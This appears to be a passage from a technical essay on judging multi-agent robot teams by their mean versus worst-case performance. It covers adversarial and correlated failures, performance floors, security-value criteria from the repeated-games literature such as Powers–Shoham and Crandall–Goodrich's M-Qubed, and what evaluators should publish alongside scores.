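A failure rate from maintenance records is a poor guide if somebody can cause failures on purpose. Disabling a robot in team A prevents 18 deliveries, while disabling one in team B prevents only four. A is therefore the more attractive target, so the owner's choice of A may itself raise the failure rate. The usual formula for the mean assumes that the rate doesn't depend on which team is chosen.

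Wald analysed decisions as a zero-sum game between the decision maker and nature. This model fits an attacker, who can choose to strike during the busiest shift, better than it fits a worn motor. But real attackers have limits. If they can reach team A in at most 5% of episodes, A's mean is still at least 19.1, which is more than B achieves without any attack. The worst case is the right criterion when an opponent can repeat an attack at will. When opponents have limited access, the evaluator should search for the most harmful attack within those limits.

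Irreversible harm is a problem for the mean per episode, because that figure assumes that another episode follows. Suppose a failure in team A starts a fire that closes the warehouse for good, while B's failures remain harmless. A still has the higher expected return on the first shift. Its expected total after $n$ shifts is

$$19.1\,\big(1+0.95+\dots+0.95^{\,n-1}\big)$$

B's total is $17.8\,n$, which is higher than A's expected total from the fourth shift onwards. After 100 shifts, A's expected total is about 380 deliveries and B's is 1,780. Someone who prefers the mean can correctly reply that this is still an expected value, just over a longer period. But a mean over separate test episodes can't measure such harm, because every test starts with an undamaged warehouse.

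Injuries and deaths raise a different problem because many people refuse to trade them for any number of deliveries. Wald noted that when some errors cause deaths and others only lose money, it may be desirable to set a limit on one kind of error. Villin and colleagues recommend using worst-case return when falling below some threshold is unacceptable, as with casualties in surgery. Both examples support a minimum standard, but they don't show that a team should keep improving its worst case after meeting that standard.

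Wide deployment can make rare failures almost certain to happen somewhere. If one episode in a million goes badly wrong and a company runs ten million episodes a year, it should expect ten such failures a year, and the chance of at least one is 99.995%. The mean already includes those ten failures, so their near-certainty alone is not a reason to plan for the worst case.

Having many copies of a team often strengthens the case for judging it by its mean. With 100 warehouses and independent failures, teams like A make about 1,910 deliveries per shift in total, compared with 1,780 for teams like B. Failures affect a small and fairly steady share of the warehouses, so A's total is higher on more than 99% of shifts.

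This changes if the failures have a common cause. All the warehouses may run the same software, and one faulty update could disable a robot in each of them at once. The A teams would then make 200 deliveries in total and the B teams 1,400. The long-run mean is the same as with independent failures, but that doesn't help customers who need their orders that day. An evaluator can account for this by treating the whole fleet as one team and a shared fault as one of the test cases. The mean is also the wrong criterion if a single accident could shut down every warehouse, because the loss would then extend far beyond the episode in which it happened.

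### Maximising the mean above a floor

An owner who needs a minimum standard but cares about ordinary performance can maximise the mean subject to a floor $L$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \bar g(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{c} g_c(\pi)\ge L$$

Here $\bar g$ is the mean at the expected failure rate and $g_c$ is the average return in case $c$. With failures in 5% of episodes, A is the better choice for floors up to 2, and B is the better choice for floors above 2 and up to 14. Neither team is acceptable for floors above 14.

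A floor on worst-case performance is easier to discuss than a weight on the mean. A warehouse with a contract for ten deliveries per shift has an obvious floor of ten, but few owners could say whether to give the mean a weight of 0.85 or 0.95. A floor also prevents a high mean from making up for an unacceptable failure, as it can in a weighted score.

The main disadvantage of a floor is its sharp cut-off. With a floor of 14, a team with a worst case of 13.9 fails, however high its mean. Noise makes this worse because a measured minimum tends to be too low, so a team exactly at the floor will fail at least half the time. Teams near the floor therefore need a retest, and the evaluator should decide beforehand whether an uncertain result counts as a pass.

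A floor can also be impossible to meet, for example if the suite contains a partner with whom no team can reach it. The Hodges–Lehmann rule avoids this by setting the floor relative to the best worst case that any team can achieve, which for these two teams means $L = 14 - C$. At least one team always passes, but passing doesn't guarantee that the team is good enough for the job.

### Different standards for different partners

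A single criterion for all partners may ask too little with good partners or too much with bad ones. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, therefore set different standards depending on who the other players are. They study repeated games in which agents know the payoffs, observe each other's actions and want a high average payoff. No agent can learn to do well against arbitrarily complex opponents, so its designer has to guess which kinds it will meet. The guess may be wrong, and some of the others may be using the same algorithm. For two players, the criterion has a requirement for each situation:

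| Other player | Required average payoff |
|---|---|
| A member of the target class | At least $V_{BR}-\epsilon$, where $V_{BR}$ is the payoff of the best response |
| A copy of the agent | Pareto efficient, so no outcome is better for one copy without being worse for the other |
| Anyone at all | At least $SV-\epsilon$, where $SV$ is the security value |

The security value is the highest payoff that an agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do:

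$$SV_i=\max_{\pi_i}\min_{\pi_{-i}}V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

The prisoner's dilemma shows why a floor alone is too weak. If mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, an agent that always defects gets at least 1, so it meets the floor. But it averages about 1 against Tit-for-Tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, when it could get 3 by cooperating. If Tit-for-Tat is in the target class, the permanent defector fails the requirement for that class. It also fails with its own copy, because each gets 1 instead of 3.

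Powers and Shoham proposed an earlier version of the criterion in 2004. Crandall and Goodrich (2005), in *Learning to Compete, Compromise, and Cooperate in Repeated General-Sum Games*, ask for two properties. An agent should never learn strategies whose average payoff is below its security value, and it should offer and accept compromises that give it a higher payoff. They warn that always playing the safest strategy may be "irrational", because it may earn much less than the agent could realistically expect. Of the eight earlier learning algorithms they list, three had the security property, but two of these never learned to compromise with copies of themselves, and the third did so only in cooperative games.

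Crandall and Goodrich's (2010) algorithm, M-Qubed, combines an optimistic rule with a cautious one. The optimistic rule takes the action with the highest estimated value if that value exceeds the security value. The cautious rule plays the safe strategy if the average payoff so far is too low. Whenever the optimistic rule earns less than the security value, the agent becomes more likely to use the cautious one. Crandall and Goodrich prove that M-Qubed is secure. They also report that it learned to cooperate with copies of itself in a wide range of games and was highly effective in tournaments with 17 learning algorithms.

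The three requirements of Powers and colleagues roughly match, in order, the cooperation, ideal and failure sets of Phan and colleagues. The match is only rough because the lowest score in 40 cases does not guarantee a minimum score against every possible agent.

Such a guarantee may also be worthless for a cooperative team. In Overcooked, a partner who blocks the plate dispenser reduces the security value to zero, so every policy meets the guarantee. A useful guarantee has to cover a restricted set of partners, for example those with whom the team can still deliver some soup.

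The requirements also apply only after an initial period of exploration, because some early mistakes are permanent. Powers and colleagues imagine one opponent that cooperates until the agent first defects, and another that cooperates until the agent first cooperates. No agent can do as well as possible against both, because its first move ends one opponent's cooperation. The criterion does not penalize that first move, so it is unsuitable where a first mistake could injure someone. The floor also applies to an average over many rounds, so the payoff in a single round may be much lower.

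An agent that insists on a guaranteed minimum can also be exploited when interests conflict. In Crandall and Goodrich's version of Chicken, each player can dare or yield. A player who dares against one who yields gets 3.5 and the other gets 2, while two daring players get 1 each. The security value is 2. An opponent who knows that the agent insists on at least 2 can dare every time, and the agent must then yield to get its 2. Robots that share all their rewards have no reason to do this to each other, but robots from competing companies in a shared aisle might.

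### Odd cases, cautious teams and known tests

A minimum depends on a single case, so one odd case can decide a ranking. Suppose one team averages 15 in 39 of 40 cases and 3 in the last, where a foreign robot parks on the only charger. A rival averages 5 in all 40. The rival has the better worst case, although the first team delivers three times as much in the other 39 cases. If nobody expects the charger problem to be common, the mean of the four lowest cases seems a fairer comparison. It is 12 for the first team and 5 for the rival.

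But a robot can park on a charger, and the test is meant to find such weaknesses. The evaluator should decide whether a case is realistic before seeing which team fails it, since otherwise someone will dismiss every embarrassing failure as unrealistic. A worst-case criterion still requires the evaluator to judge how likely failures are, because leaving a case out treats it as impossible and including it lets it determine the whole score.

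Caution can lower ordinary performance. Team B's members give up two deliveries in every normal episode, and at a failure rate of 5% they recover only part of that loss. The size of the loss in real teams has to be measured. RADAR performed slightly worse in most of the cooperation tests, while maximin training in the Overcooked experiments also raised the mean. A new training method can improve the mean and the worst case together because most trained teams are far from the best they could be. Once a team is close to its limits, a further gain in one is more likely to lower the other. Crandall and Goodrich, in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, write that security and efficiency often require completely different behaviour, but they are discussing games in which players' interests can conflict.

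Designers can also train against a published test set. This can inflate any score, but a minimum is especially easy to raise because the designer only has to fix the few lowest cases. The score then rises even if the team remains just as vulnerable to other failures. The maximin policy in Overcooked showed a similar gap between its performance with familiar and unseen partners, although nobody was trying to game the test.

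Hiding the test partners, as the Melting Pot protocol does, prevents this. But outsiders then can't check whether a low score comes from a realistic failure or a badly designed case. A reasonable compromise is to publish the procedure for generating partners along with one set of examples, test on a second set from new training runs, and publish the second set when it is no longer used.

### What to publish with the score

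Readers have different failure rates, opponents and floors, so no single score can serve them all. An owner with spare robots in the next room may reasonably choose A, and a hospital with the same test results may choose B. Both can work out their own ranking if the evaluator publishes:

- the mean return in every test case, including the intact team, with the number of episodes and training runs and the spread between them
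- which members change in each case, what the new or faulty ones do and when the change happens
- how often each case should occur in use, as a range if necessary, or a plain statement that nobody knows
- the best return that anyone has achieved in each case, which readers need for regret
- how the evaluator chose the cases, and whether the team's designers had access to them
- any harm that the return leaves out, such as injuries or damaged stock

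Readers can calculate every criterion in the table of rankings for teams A and B from the four returns and a failure rate they supply. Neither the two means alone nor the two minimums alone would be enough.

When an evaluator compares two teams, it also helps to report the failure rate at which their means are equal. Few owners know whether their failure rate is 4% or 6%, but many could say with some confidence whether it is above or below a crossover rate of one in seven.
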